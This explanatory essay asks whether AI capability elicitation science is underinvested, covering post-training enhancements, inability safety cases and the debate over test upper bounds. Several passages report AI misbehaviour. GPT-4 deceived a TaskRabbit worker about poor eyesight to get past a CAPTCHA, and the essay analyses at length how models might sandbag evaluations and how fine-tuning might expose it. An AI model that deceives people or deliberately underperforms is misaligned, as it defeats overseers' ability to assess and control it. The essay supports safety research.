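# Is capability elicitation science underinvested compared with other AI alignment research?

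## Capability elicitation and why safety decisions came to depend on it, 2020–2023

Capability elicitation is the work of finding out the most an AI system can do. Developers have often justified releasing a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) by saying that it lacks some dangerous ability. How far that claim can be trusted depends on how hard someone tried to prove it wrong. Some researchers and funders think this work gets too little money, staff and recognition compared with other AI safety research. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker in the field, warned in a call for proposals that tests of what models can do were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". The opposing view is that claims of inability become outdated as models improve, so the same people would do more lasting good by learning to understand, supervise or train models better.

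### What elicitation is

In 2022, language models often failed school maths problems that needed three or four steps when a user simply asked for the answer. The same models did much better if the prompt contained a few worked solutions, because they then wrote out their own steps before answering. This technique is called chain-of-thought prompting. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) found that, on one set of maths problems, worked solutions improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than increasing its size to 540 billion parameters did. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.)

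Tools and a little extra training had similar effects. Davidson and colleagues describe a 6.7-billion-parameter model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, and then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on maths. Another team gave a copy of its model extra training, known as fine-tuning, in marking solutions. The original model wrote a hundred attempts at each problem, and the team submitted the one with the highest mark. A 6-billion-parameter model with this marker outscored a 175-billion-parameter model that had only been fine-tuned on correct answers.

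Capability elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, fine-tuning or extra computation to bring out the best performance a model can reach on a task. The elicitation gap is the difference between that best performance and the score a test actually found. Nobody observes this gap directly. Solving a problem shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may just not have been given the right prompt. *Powering Up Capability Evaluations* (Casper, 2024) makes the same point about safety tests. If testers only feed a model inputs and read its outputs, the worst behaviour they provoke is a minimum for the harm it could do, so these tests tend to underestimate danger.

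For a safety decision, the effort needed to get a capability from a model matters more than whether the method counts as elicitation or teaching. The difference between the two is a matter of degree, and one can fairly object that a calculator is not part of the model or that enough fine-tuning amounts to teaching a new skill. But if a malicious user can attach the calculator in an afternoon, the developer has released the model plus the calculator.

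The term "evals" covers at least three kinds of work. Building a test means writing the tasks, the software environment and the scoring rules. Running a test means getting access to a model, giving it the tasks and reporting the score. Elicitation science is research on how well elicitation works and how far its results bound what a model can do. Researchers study, for example, whether another month of prompt-writing would have raised the score by two points or by forty, and whether fine-tuning reveals abilities that prompting misses.

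Running a test involves some elicitation, since somebody has to write the prompt. But an organisation can run a hundred tests without learning how far the results understate what a model can do, and it can employ many testers without anyone who studies that gap. A figure for spending on "evaluations" is therefore a poor guide to spending on elicitation science, which is the part most in dispute.

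### Cheap gains on finished models

The early discoveries had little to do with safety. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers introduced GPT-3 and showed that a large model could pick up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, with no further training. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a 6.7-billion-parameter version with examples beat the 175-billion-parameter version without them. In 2021, another group had models write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" before the final answer, which helped with arithmetic. Chain-of-thought prompting followed in 2022. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) points out that GPT-3 had by then existed for many months, and uses the case to illustrate "capability overhang", meaning that a model can have abilities unknown to the research community, including the people who built it.

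Davidson and colleagues tried to measure such gains from post-training enhancements, meaning anything that improves a model after its main training run. Because points on a maths test are hard to compare with points on a reading test, they converted each improvement into the extra training computation ("compute") that would have produced it. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores *p* on a test, and *p\** with the enhancement. If an unenhanced model would need compute *C′* to reach *p\**, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*. In the PaLM case, both versions had trained on the same amount of text, so compute is proportional to the number of parameters and the gain is about 540/62, or roughly 9.

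Most enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some above 20. The variation in gains between tasks is at least as striking as their typical size.

| Enhancement (estimates by Davidson and colleagues) | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as share of the original | Cost of each use, as multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on SuperGLUE, about 2 on two other tests | none | 5 to 50 |
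| Chain of thought | about 9 on two sets of maths problems, less on other maths tests | none | up to 10 |
| Calculator, search and other tools | over 20 on maths and factual questions, none on translation | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Model that marks 100 attempts | over 26 on maths problems | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Agent software that searches over possible actions | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 |
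| Training on human instructions and preferences | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | about 0.3% | 1 |

These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, and the researchers who produced those results had some reason to pick tests that made their method look good. The PaLM figure is probably too high, because the largest PaLM was trained on too little text for its size, and later models gave smaller gains. A very large ratio can also mean only that bigger models barely improve on the test. The team doubted the fit behind one such estimate, a ratio of 1.2 million for a model fine-tuned on scientific papers. For agents that run code or browse the web, the ratio is often meaningless, because no bare language model of any size can do the task.

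Even with these caveats, the overall finding holds. Inexpensive changes to a finished model could match the gain from ten or a hundred times more training compute, usually for under 1% of the original training cost, so far more people could afford them than could afford to train a frontier model. The survey suggested that combining enhancements might bring diminishing returns, but it lacked the data to check, and it left open whether the gains have a ceiling. A developer needs to know that ceiling to claim that a model *cannot* do something.

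### How test results came to carry safety decisions

An early attempt to make such a claim about a frontier model involved GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI gave early access to ARC Evals, a small team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that later became the independent organisation METR. The team wanted to know whether the model could replicate autonomously, meaning survive on a rented server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to copy itself.

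ARC Evals described its tests on its home page at the time. The team put a model in a loop that repeatedly prompted it for its next action, and gave it a remote server, a browser and room to reason in writing. If an action was safe and legal, the team carried it out and returned the result. Otherwise they simulated the result, for instance by diverting an email to a colleague who replied as the intended recipient. The elicitation was modest. When the model got stuck, the team made simple adjustments to the prompt and tried again.

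OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model, reports that preliminary tests found GPT-4 "ineffective" at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The model did better on individual steps, and in one exchange it got a TaskRabbit worker to help it past a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. The card also discloses that ARC Evals, which ran the tests, could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that was released. That version could handle longer text and was better at solving problems, both relevant to weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. The negative result therefore applied to a weaker system than the one the public received. According to a passage of the card reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning.

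The team's fuller report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), drew a similarly narrow conclusion after testing four agents on twelve tasks. The agents could find a password in a set of files, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet. The accompanying post, *ARC Evals new report*, judged it highly unlikely that casual users without fine-tuning access could get these versions of GPT-4 or Claude near the replication threshold. It added that better prompts and agent software made a significant difference, and that a company's ordinary fine-tuning could unintentionally raise the relevant abilities. The inability claim therefore applied only to casual users without fine-tuning access, and the developer's next routine update could invalidate it.

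In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, set out a formal role for tests like these in developers' decisions. Their paper separates dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do extreme harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would. They proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued goals its makers did not intend. Developers would then use the results to decide whether to start or pause a training run, whether to deploy the model, and how tightly to secure it. Because the group expected alignment evaluations to be the hardest to build, early decisions were bound to depend mostly on capability evaluations.

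The same paper says evaluators should use prompting or fine-tuning to bring out "latent capabilities", but should not trust the results too much. It also warns that a technique that draws a dangerous skill out of one model may work on similar models held by people who would misuse them, so researchers should be careful about sharing it. This is a valid argument against publishing elicitation research openly, at least for the most sensitive skills. Such caution also means that a count of published papers will miss some of the work.

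ARC Evals meanwhile illustrated the logic of these decisions on its home page with an example of a safety argument, "This AI model can't autonomously replicate", which is simple and which anyone can check by experiment. Once a model could replicate autonomously, its developer would need a different argument, such as that the model had restricted powers and was kept under strong security, or that it had been shown to be aligned. ARC Evals was exploring voluntary standards under which a model that passed the replication threshold would trigger requirements for security, monitoring and alignment. The fuller theory of safety arguments, and of the "safety cases" that contain them, came in 2024.

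Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* turned the pattern into a company rule. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Models that reached a capability threshold moved up a level and required stricter safeguards. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the original to 19 September 2023. A later edition describes the policy as a "first-of-its-kind public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards were in place. The company has rewritten it several times since, and models have reached thresholds that were remote in 2023. Under a rule like this, if a test fails to show that a model has reached a threshold, the report is misleading and the company doesn't apply the stricter safeguards.

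Anthropic made some allowance for this. Davidson and colleagues report that it counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated the threshold as met once the model passed half the tasks. They call such a margin a safety buffer, and recommend using one along with the best available enhancements during testing. With a low pass mark, testers can catch a model that succeeds occasionally, but not one that scores zero until somebody finds the right tool. The survey by Davidson and colleagues includes several agents that did things no bare model could do. To set the buffer properly, a company would have to know roughly how large the elicitation gap was.

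Davidson and colleagues also argue that a developer can worry less if it monitors how customers use its model, because it can then notice a dangerous enhancement and block it. Such a developer needs neither exhaustive elicitation beforehand nor as wide a buffer. This works while the model runs only on the company's own servers, but not once its weights (the numbers that make up the model) are public or stolen.

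### What "underinvested" could mean

Elicitation science competes for people with several other lines of research. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Those working on scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. Alignment training is meant to make a model do what its developers and users intend.

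Calling elicitation science underinvested compared with other alignment research could mean that its share of the effort is too small given how much decisions depend on it. This would be true if companies release models mainly because tests found no dangerous ability, while only a handful of people study whether such tests are reliable. Staff counts and company safety reports are the relevant evidence. But a mismatch does not by itself show that moving people into the field would help, because an important problem can still be intractable.

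An economist would more likely ask whether one more researcher or dollar would reduce risk more in elicitation than in interpretability or oversight. That depends on how quickly extra work closes the gap and how long the answer can still change a decision. The return could be high even in a well-staffed field, or low in a neglected one.

Capability elicitation may also have too few resources to do its job, regardless of what other agendas receive. In that case, the remedy may be new money, without moving anyone off interpretability. Open Philanthropy's warning is most naturally read this way, since the organization compares capability tests with what governments and companies expect of them and does not claim that another field has too much.

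## The inability argument and what it asks of elicitation, 2024

How much elicitation science matters depends on how much relies on its results. In 2023 this was hard to judge because companies published test scores and thresholds but mostly did not explain why a model that failed a test was safe to release. In 2024 several groups wrote out that reasoning and found where weak elicitation would make it fail.

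A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The format comes from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and rail. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Under the company rules of 2023, a test that found nothing left the ordinary safeguards in place. A developer writing a safety case also has to show that the test would have found the capability if the model had it.

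### Four kinds of safety argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four types and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant, who could not take the diamond even if nobody guarded it. A developer making this argument claims that its model could not cause a catastrophe even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power and no restrictions. In a control argument, the robber is in jail. The model may be capable of harm, but monitoring and other restrictions prevent it.

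In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could do serious harm but argues that it will reliably behave as intended, including in situations that nobody tested. The developer must therefore rule out that the model is behaving well only while it waits for a good opportunity to misbehave. In a deference argument, the developer relies on AI advisers' judgment that the model is safe, having first established that the advisers are honest and judge safety at least as well as people do.

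Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start with inability arguments and move through the other types as models became more powerful. Each type draws on different research. Inability arguments need capability tests and elicitation, while they list interpretability among the methods that support trustworthiness arguments. So the disagreement about where safety researchers should work is partly about which arguments developers will need, and how soon.

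The same paper rates each argument on three scales. Capability tests score "strong" for practicality, because a frontier company could do the work within a year without fundamental research advances. They also score "strong" for the confidence they could give, because a good enough inability argument doesn't depend on the others. They score "weak" for scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too, such as surviving and making money on the internet.

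Clymer and colleagues qualified the practicality rating. Developers could build and run the tests without further research, but "carefully characterizing the assumptions behind them could require significant research progress". The main assumption was that fine-tuning reliably brings out what a model can do, so the most practical safety argument still depended on unfinished work in elicitation science.

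### A template for cyberattacks

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) applied the inability argument to one kind of risk. They came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. They chose inability because it was the simplest and best understood argument and developers already relied on it, openly or not. The AI Security Institute's summary of the work, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, describes inability as the implicit argument behind any use of capability tests to show that a system is safe.

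The template starts from the broad claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. It treats known kinds of attack separately from new ones. Evaluators cannot test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for new kinds the developer relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline quickly. The argument for known kinds has five steps.

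| Step | What the developer has to show | If elicitation was weak |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | The list includes the easiest routes to serious harm, such as a technical non-expert using the model to find or exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure | Holds |
| Proxy tasks | Hacking puzzles predict real skill, and the pass marks match what people of different skill levels can do | Holds |
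| Evaluation settings | The tests cover the ways in which an attacker would use the model | **Fails** if nobody builds the agent software that a skilled attacker would build |
| Results | The model scores below the pass mark, and evaluators brought out as much of its ability as the risk model requires | **Fails** |
| Supported claim | The model cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or higher, so the risk is acceptable | **Fails**, because it rests on the results |

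The puzzles are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a system to find a hidden string of characters. Ideally, evaluators would set the pass marks by watching non-experts and apprentices attempt the same puzzles with only an internet search to help them. These early steps can go wrong for reasons unrelated to elicitation. For example, volunteers may lack a real attacker's motivation, and evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks on which the model does badly.

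Developers need to test only the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This keeps the work feasible, but if evaluators wrongly conclude that the model fails at the easiest attacks, they also have no grounds for thinking it would fail at the rest.

For the results to count, the developer must rule out two kinds of under-elicitation. One is sandbagging, deliberate underperformance by the model, which Goemans and colleagues thought very unlikely in 2024 models. The other, which they call "prosaic", is that evaluators did not try hard enough. How hard they need to try depends on the attacker, and a modest effort may be enough for an unskilled one. For a sophisticated attacker, evaluators should repeatedly try new prompts, tools, agent software and fine-tuning on a separate set of practice tasks, until the model no longer fails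 for trivial reasons and further effort brings little improvement. Ideally, they stop only when they know of no method that would predictably raise the score by much.

That standard covers only methods the evaluators know about. Goemans and colleagues suggest following public leaderboards, but concede that people who find a better technique may keep it secret. A government might also have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private database of software flaws. In both cases, the proposed remedy is a threshold low enough that a model performing somewhat better in the real world than in the evaluation would still not be dangerous. As with Anthropic's safety buffer, the developer needs a rough estimate of the elicitation gap to set the threshold sensibly.

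Reviewers can check some of this by reading the transcripts, asking for a record of what the evaluators tried, and looking at whether fine-tuning changed the score. But Goemans and colleagues assumed, without giving evidence, that sandbagging and lack of effort are the only important sources of under-elicitation. The template was a proof of concept and covered no actual model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an inability case that Google DeepMind later published for one of its own models.

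### When elicitation limits the risk

Evaluators could follow every recommendation in the template and still not know whether they had found the model's best performance. Joshua Clymer, who led the work on the four argument types, later examined this problem in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound, a score the model will not exceed in actual use.

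The model could exceed the bound in two ways. First, people might get more out of it than the testers did, for instance with better agent software. Clymer calls the work of ruling this out "human-bounding" elicitation. Second, something about real use might unlock an ability that the model didn't show in the test. Ruling that out is "generalization-bounding" elicitation.

For human misuse, the argument compares the labour and skill of testers with those of attackers. Suppose a company is worried about lone terrorists and pays a hundred full-time contractors to try to misuse its model. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are probably more skilled, so the terrorists are unlikely to extract anything the contractors cannot. The contractors cannot outdo the whole community that publishes new techniques, but they can read the same publications as the terrorists, so they stay ahead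 of them if the company repeats the exercise as techniques improve.

No such comparison is available when the worry is the model's own behaviour. One method here is to prompt a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. This is convenient, because the same version serves for every test. But a low score is reassuring only if three claims hold:

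- The developer has listed the ways in which the model might underperform. Clymer's own list includes sandbagging, a lingering aversion to harmful tasks, and a habit of imitating people when the model could do better by working in its own way.
- Helpful-only training has removed most of them. This is plausible for a general aversion to harm, which would show up on many tasks and give trainers many chances to correct it.
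- Whatever training did not remove is unlikely to be present. The difficult case is a model that holds back only on the few tasks that matter most, and so never reveals the habit in ordinary training.

For the last claim, a developer can check whether the model can come up with sandbagging as a strategy. It can also look for suspicious patterns, such as a sudden drop in a skill that had improved steadily from model to model, or failures on easy problems alongside success on hard ones. Clymer did not think the models of the time could sandbag that selectively, though he noted that nobody had investigated this rigorously. The pattern checks are limited because many skills improve unevenly without any deception.

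A developer who cannot rule out sandbagging can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, training it on one set of examples and measuring it on another. This method instead requires that, if the model would underperform on the test examples, it is also likely to underperform on the training examples, where the developer can correct it. The training signal must also penalise underperformance, and the penalty must remove it.

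With few examples, the training may not include any task on which the model holds back. Clymer imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model holds back on a single task and that task is in the test half, the developer sees a low score after fine-tuning and wrongly concludes that the model lacks the ability. Thousands of similar tasks would make this unlikely, but dangerous tasks are scarce and expert demonstrations are expensive. The developer also cannot simply make the training tasks closely resemble the test tasks, because the model may then learn a skill it did not have before.

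Long answers pose a further problem because the model is fine-tuned on text that people wrote, but in the test it continues its own text. A model that can distinguish the two could imitate the demonstrations faithfully and still do badly in the test. One proposed remedy is to mix human-written and model-written passages irregularly, so that the model cannot predict which comes next.

Even with plenty of examples, the training signal may be too weak. Training on human ratings can only penalise underperformance that the raters recognise. Training on demonstrations requires people who can do the task as well as the model could at its best. People can partly compensate by spending a week on a demonstration that an AI agent would produce in five minutes. But agents often work in ways people would not think to demonstrate. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about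 eight times as often as the human participants. An agent that learned to copy the participants might perform worse.

Reinforcement learning does not need expert demonstrations because it rewards results instead of copying. However, it can only strengthen strategies that the model tries, so if a model deliberately avoids its best strategy, training will never reward that strategy. People can suggest strategies they are able to think of, and this may be enough to deal with the most blatant cases.

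There are also reasons to expect fine-tuning to work. A model that sandbags has to follow some line of reasoning such as "I should do badly here", and Redwood Research points out that a few examples may remove such a simple rule, just as a few examples can remove refusals. Clymer judges the effectiveness of elicitation overall to be "a messy empirical question". Researchers had already begun to test it on models they trained to hide their abilities. In one such study, *The Elicitation Game*, fine-tuning recovered those abilities best.

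### The objection that tests set only lower bounds

More researchers could help to answer an empirical question, but Barnett and Thiergart (2024) doubted that any amount of testing could give developers the answer they want. The two work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they argued that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether someone else could have made a failing model succeed.

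Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark's buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When Google's Project Naptime put the same model into new agent software, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

This example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Barnett and Thiergart draw. It shows that the original evaluators used poor agent software, a fault that better elicitation fixed. But the first score contained no sign of the problem, so an evaluator who stopped at 5% could have reported an inability in good faith. Barnett and Thiergart would add that the same could be true of an evaluator who stops at 71%, or after a year of elicitation.

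They also point to learning during use. A model may be partly competent at each skill that a dangerous task requires, and learn the rest from the material it is working with. Testing the skills separately would not show how much the model could learn this way.

How much the objection matters depends on the threat. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) examined the assumptions behind capability tests: that evaluators have thought of every relevant threat, that a model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail the real ones, and that elicitation was adequate. They concluded that developers might be able to justify all of these when the danger is misuse by people, because evaluators then need only outperform the attackers. As long as nobody steals the model, evaluators can have advantages such as access to a version without refusals and permission to fine-tune it, though a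 hostile government would still be much harder to outperform than an amateur.

When a model acts on its own, the developer has no human attacker to benchmark against. Evaluators would have to find something close to the true limit of the model's abilities, including strategies that no person would think of, and Barnett and Thiergart saw no way to justify a claim that they had. This agrees fairly closely with Clymer's analysis, in which comparing labour and skill settles the case of human attackers but the model's own behaviour remains difficult. Clymer, however, treats the difficult part as open to experiment, whereas Barnett and Thiergart regard it as a fundamental limit of any method that judges a model by its behaviour. They therefore favoured research that would move the field away from depending on capability tests. If they are right, more money for elicitation would improve the assessment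 of misuse but would not make the inability argument work for autonomous systems.

One reply is that a developer does not need the exact upper bound if the model is far enough below the danger line. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the model easier versions of a dangerous task. If it manages only the simplest, the distance to the real task is a margin of safety. Nobody worries that GPT-2, released in 2019, could cause a catastrophe with the right prompt. Barnett and Thiergart also want much more cautious thresholds, so they too accept the use of margins. The dispute is over whether anyone can tell how wide the margin should be, and the jump from 5% to 71% suggests that a small one offers little protection.

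Forecasts are one way to decide how wide the safety margin should be. A sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for a year's expected gains from better prompts and agent software, and requires a new safety case once actual gains use it up. In the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models, conceded that tests could not provide strict guarantees about future elicitation, but thought probabilistic predictions were achievable. Evaluators would estimate a range for how capable the model might become, and the developer would act if the top of that range, such as the 95% upper bound, reached the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart reply that forecasters have no track record yet, and that a new technique can raise many abilities at once.

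Periodic retesting makes the forecast less important. If better agent software appears six months after release, the developer can rerun the tests with it and withdraw the model if the result is alarming. Like monitoring, this works only while the developer alone holds the weights. Otherwise, the first assessment has to cover every technique people later invent.

All of these replies require knowledge that elicitation researchers would have to supply. A developer needs data on past elicitation gaps to choose a margin, a record of how scores rose over time to make a forecast, and the latest techniques to make a retest worth running.

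### How much a negative result is worth

The argument so far has treated a claim of inability as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues recognised this as a weakness of their template and suggested attaching a probability to each claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) later did this for an inability argument about cyber misuse. A simplified example with invented numbers shows what elicitation contributes.

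Suppose that, before any testing, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a certain dangerous capability. Suppose also that the test never gives a false alarm and detects the capability 60% of the time when it is present. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the capability, and the test catches 120 of them and misses 80. The other 800 models also test negative. So 80 of the 880 models that test negative, or about 9%, have the capability.

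In general, if *p* is the probability before the test and *d* is the detection rate, the probability after a negative result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

| Probability before the test | After a negative result, test detects 60% | After a negative result, test detects 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 9% | about 2% |
| 70% | about 48% | about 19% |

Better elicitation raises the detection rate, which lowers the remaining probability in both rows. The absolute drop is larger in the second row, at 29 percentage points compared with 7 in the first. The better test is also more likely to find the capability. With a starting probability of 70%, it gives a positive result in 63% of cases, compared with 42% for the weaker test.

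Suppose a developer will release the model without extra safeguards only if the remaining probability is below 5%. In the first row, better elicitation changes the decision because it lowers the probability from 9% to 2%. In the second row, both 48% and 19% are too high, so the developer needs the safeguards after a negative result from either test. To get below 5%, the test would have to detect the capability about 98% of the time if the starting probability is 70%, compared with about 79% of the time if it is 20%.

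A detection rate of 98% is also much harder to demonstrate. Suppose researchers test an elicitation method on models that they know have a hidden capability. To be 95% confident that the method detects at least 79% of such capabilities, they would need about 13 cases without a miss. For 98%, they would need about 150, whereas Clymer's developer had ten dangerous tasks in total. All of the cases would also have to resemble the real model closely enough for the result to carry over.

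Running more tests does not necessarily solve this problem. Two tests that each detect a capability 60% of the time would together detect it 84% of the time if their misses were unrelated. But two teams that use the same prompts and agent software will mostly miss the same things, so the second test will add little. A developer also needs to know the detection rate to interpret its results, and finding that rate requires studying elicitation methods. If the developer believes that its test detects the capability 90% of the time when the true figure is 60%, it will put the risk in the first row at 2% when it is really 9%.

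The starting probability rises as models improve. A developer might reasonably begin near 70% if its previous model came close to the threshold and the new one is clearly stronger. The AI Security Institute similarly advised that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold. It expected developers of more capable systems to need more complex arguments, for example that safeguards prevent misuse. Buhl and colleagues also expected inability arguments to dominate early safety cases but not later ones. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts the same for models that might manipulate people.

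These later arguments still contain claims about inability. A developer that relies on safeguards against misuse, for example, must also show that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally, which again requires elicitation. Errors in elicitation do less damage there because other parts of the case can compensate. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) illustrates this by revising an earlier inability case to rely mainly on other safeguards. Many of the objections it lists would be fatal to an argument from inability alone but are less serious for the revised case.

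## The call for a science of evaluations and the first grants, 2024 to early 2025

A developer that relies on an inability argument needs to know how often its tests miss a capability and how wide a safety margin to leave. In early 2024 nobody had good data on either. That January, Apollo Research appealed for help in making such tests trustworthy in *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024), and it appealed again in November. Over roughly the same period, grant-makers committed tens of millions of dollars to evaluations. Much of it went to new tests or to organisations that do several kinds of evaluation work, so the share for elicitation science is hard to work out.

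### Apollo's case for more investment

Apollo Research began by pointing out that much already depended on evaluations. Many companies had tied their safety policies to them, and future laws might link risk thresholds to particular tests. A result that stops a release can also cost a developer a lot of money, so evaluators need methods they can defend.

Elicitation was one reason the evaluation methods of the time were inadequate. *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* points out that better prompts kept raising scores. Nobody could therefore tell whether a negative result would hold under the next prompting technique.

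Apollo hoped that evaluation would mature as other engineering fields had, with exploratory research gradually turning into strict standards. It had no detailed plan for this, and described *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* as a call for action and coordination. The paper covered much more than elicitation. When a reader suggested more precise subcategories, Apollo's researchers agreed that progress required them. But they doubted that a title limited to capability evaluations would have been better, because people would then ask why tests of a model's tendencies did not need a science too.

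Others wanted a science of evaluation for different reasons. *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a newsletter issue, supported Apollo's message but raised concerns about history and "reinventing the wheel". A year later, *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) argued that leaderboards, benchmarks and audits did not add up to an adequate system. It said that benchmark developers expected their benchmarks to become much less useful within months, and that existing methods could not assure people that a product would work well across different domains. Whether a product works well across domains is mostly a question about ordinary performance. Researchers could get much better at answering it and still not know what a determined attacker could get out of the same model.

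In November 2024, Apollo Research (2024) made a more specific case in *The Evals Gap*, which describes a gap between the tests that safety decisions require and the tests that exist. This gap is broader than the elicitation gap, and Apollo gave several reasons for it that have little to do with elicitation.

Some tests did not exist yet. The EU's AI Act, for example, placed extra duties on models with "high impact capabilities", but regulators had not specified which capabilities those were. Anthropic was still defining the capability thresholds for AI Safety Level 4, two levels above the one it had assigned to its Claude 3 models. The existing tests covered only a few of the ways a model might cause harm. Apollo Research found wide agreement on this among the developers, evaluators, academics and officials it spoke to, who regarded the tests as spot checks. It had not interviewed them systematically,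 so this is only an impression of opinion in the field.

A small team may also need several months to build one set of tests, and can still get it wrong. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, consisted of 2,294 real software problems, but researchers later found that many were underspecified or impossible to solve. Skilled software engineers had to check the problems by hand to produce a corrected version. Impossible problems make a model look weaker than it is, as poor elicitation does, but better prompting can't correct for them.

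Apollo Research called elicitation "an unsolved research question". Evaluators had no principled way to quantify how hard they had tried and no way to establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. Apollo compared them to developers who look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests. Developers search extensively for jailbreaks before release and presumably conclude that the model is hard to break, but users had broken almost every recent model within hours or days. Similarly, a few evaluators with limited time have to predict what a much larger public will get a model to do.

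Apollo had run into this problem itself when it tested OpenAI's o1-preview. It struggled to turn the results into firm recommendations, partly because it worried that it had not brought out the model's full abilities.

Apollo Research expected the gap to grow. More capable models can do more things, so evaluators have more to test, and testing an agent on a long task takes more effort than asking a chatbot questions. Evaluation results were also becoming more consequential. In 2024 most models were still below the thresholds that would trigger expensive safeguards, so a wrong result had little effect. Once a result could delay a release by months, Apollo expected developers to challenge tests they disliked, possibly in court.

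Apollo recommended more funding for building tests and for the science of evaluation, as well as for market incentives that would encourage companies to pay for both. It argued that funding only test runs would not be enough, because running a test is often a small part of the total effort and cost, for example 10%. At that share, a laboratory that spends $100,000 on running tests depends on another $900,000 of work. Apollo did not say how the remaining 90% should be divided between elicitation research and writing tasks and software.

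### Could elicitation become predictable?

Apollo tests models itself, so it stood to gain from the investment it recommended. Readers of *The Evals Gap* were more interested in whether the investment could work. One commenter, jbash, pointed out that Apollo described elicitation as unsolved and then said closing the gap was possible. He suspected Apollo had gone from "we really want this" to "therefore it must be possible".

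Another critic, whom Hobbhahn addressed as Lucas, asked what solving elicitation would mean. One answer would be a test that lets evaluators say a model will never be able to do something, whatever techniques people later invent. Lucas called this "Science-of-AI-complete", meaning that it would require solving the science of AI as a whole. He expected research to produce only better benchmarks, a library of the best prompting and fine-tuning methods, and better data on how much such methods add. Experts could then make an informed guess at the probability that a model was dangerous. Lucas thought this worth having but would not call it a solution.

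Hobbhahn had already given up on strict guarantees and proposed probabilistic forecasts instead. He wanted evaluators to report how much money, staff time and computation they had used for elicitation, then predict what ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much would achieve. They would also track the errors in their earlier predictions and adjust for them. Lucas expected the field to achieve something close to this, and the two disagreed mostly about whether such a forecast is good enough to support a safety decision.

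An example with invented numbers shows what a forecast of this kind needs. Suppose a team gets a model to solve 20% of a set of dangerous tasks after one person-month of elicitation, 25% after three and 30% after ten. Each tenfold increase in effort adds about 10 percentage points, so with *E* for effort in person-months the score is roughly

20 + 10 log₁₀ *E*.

If the pattern continues, a hundred person-months would give 40% and a thousand would give 50%. A developer with a danger threshold of 60% could then say that an attacker would probably stay below the threshold even with a hundred times the evaluators' effort.

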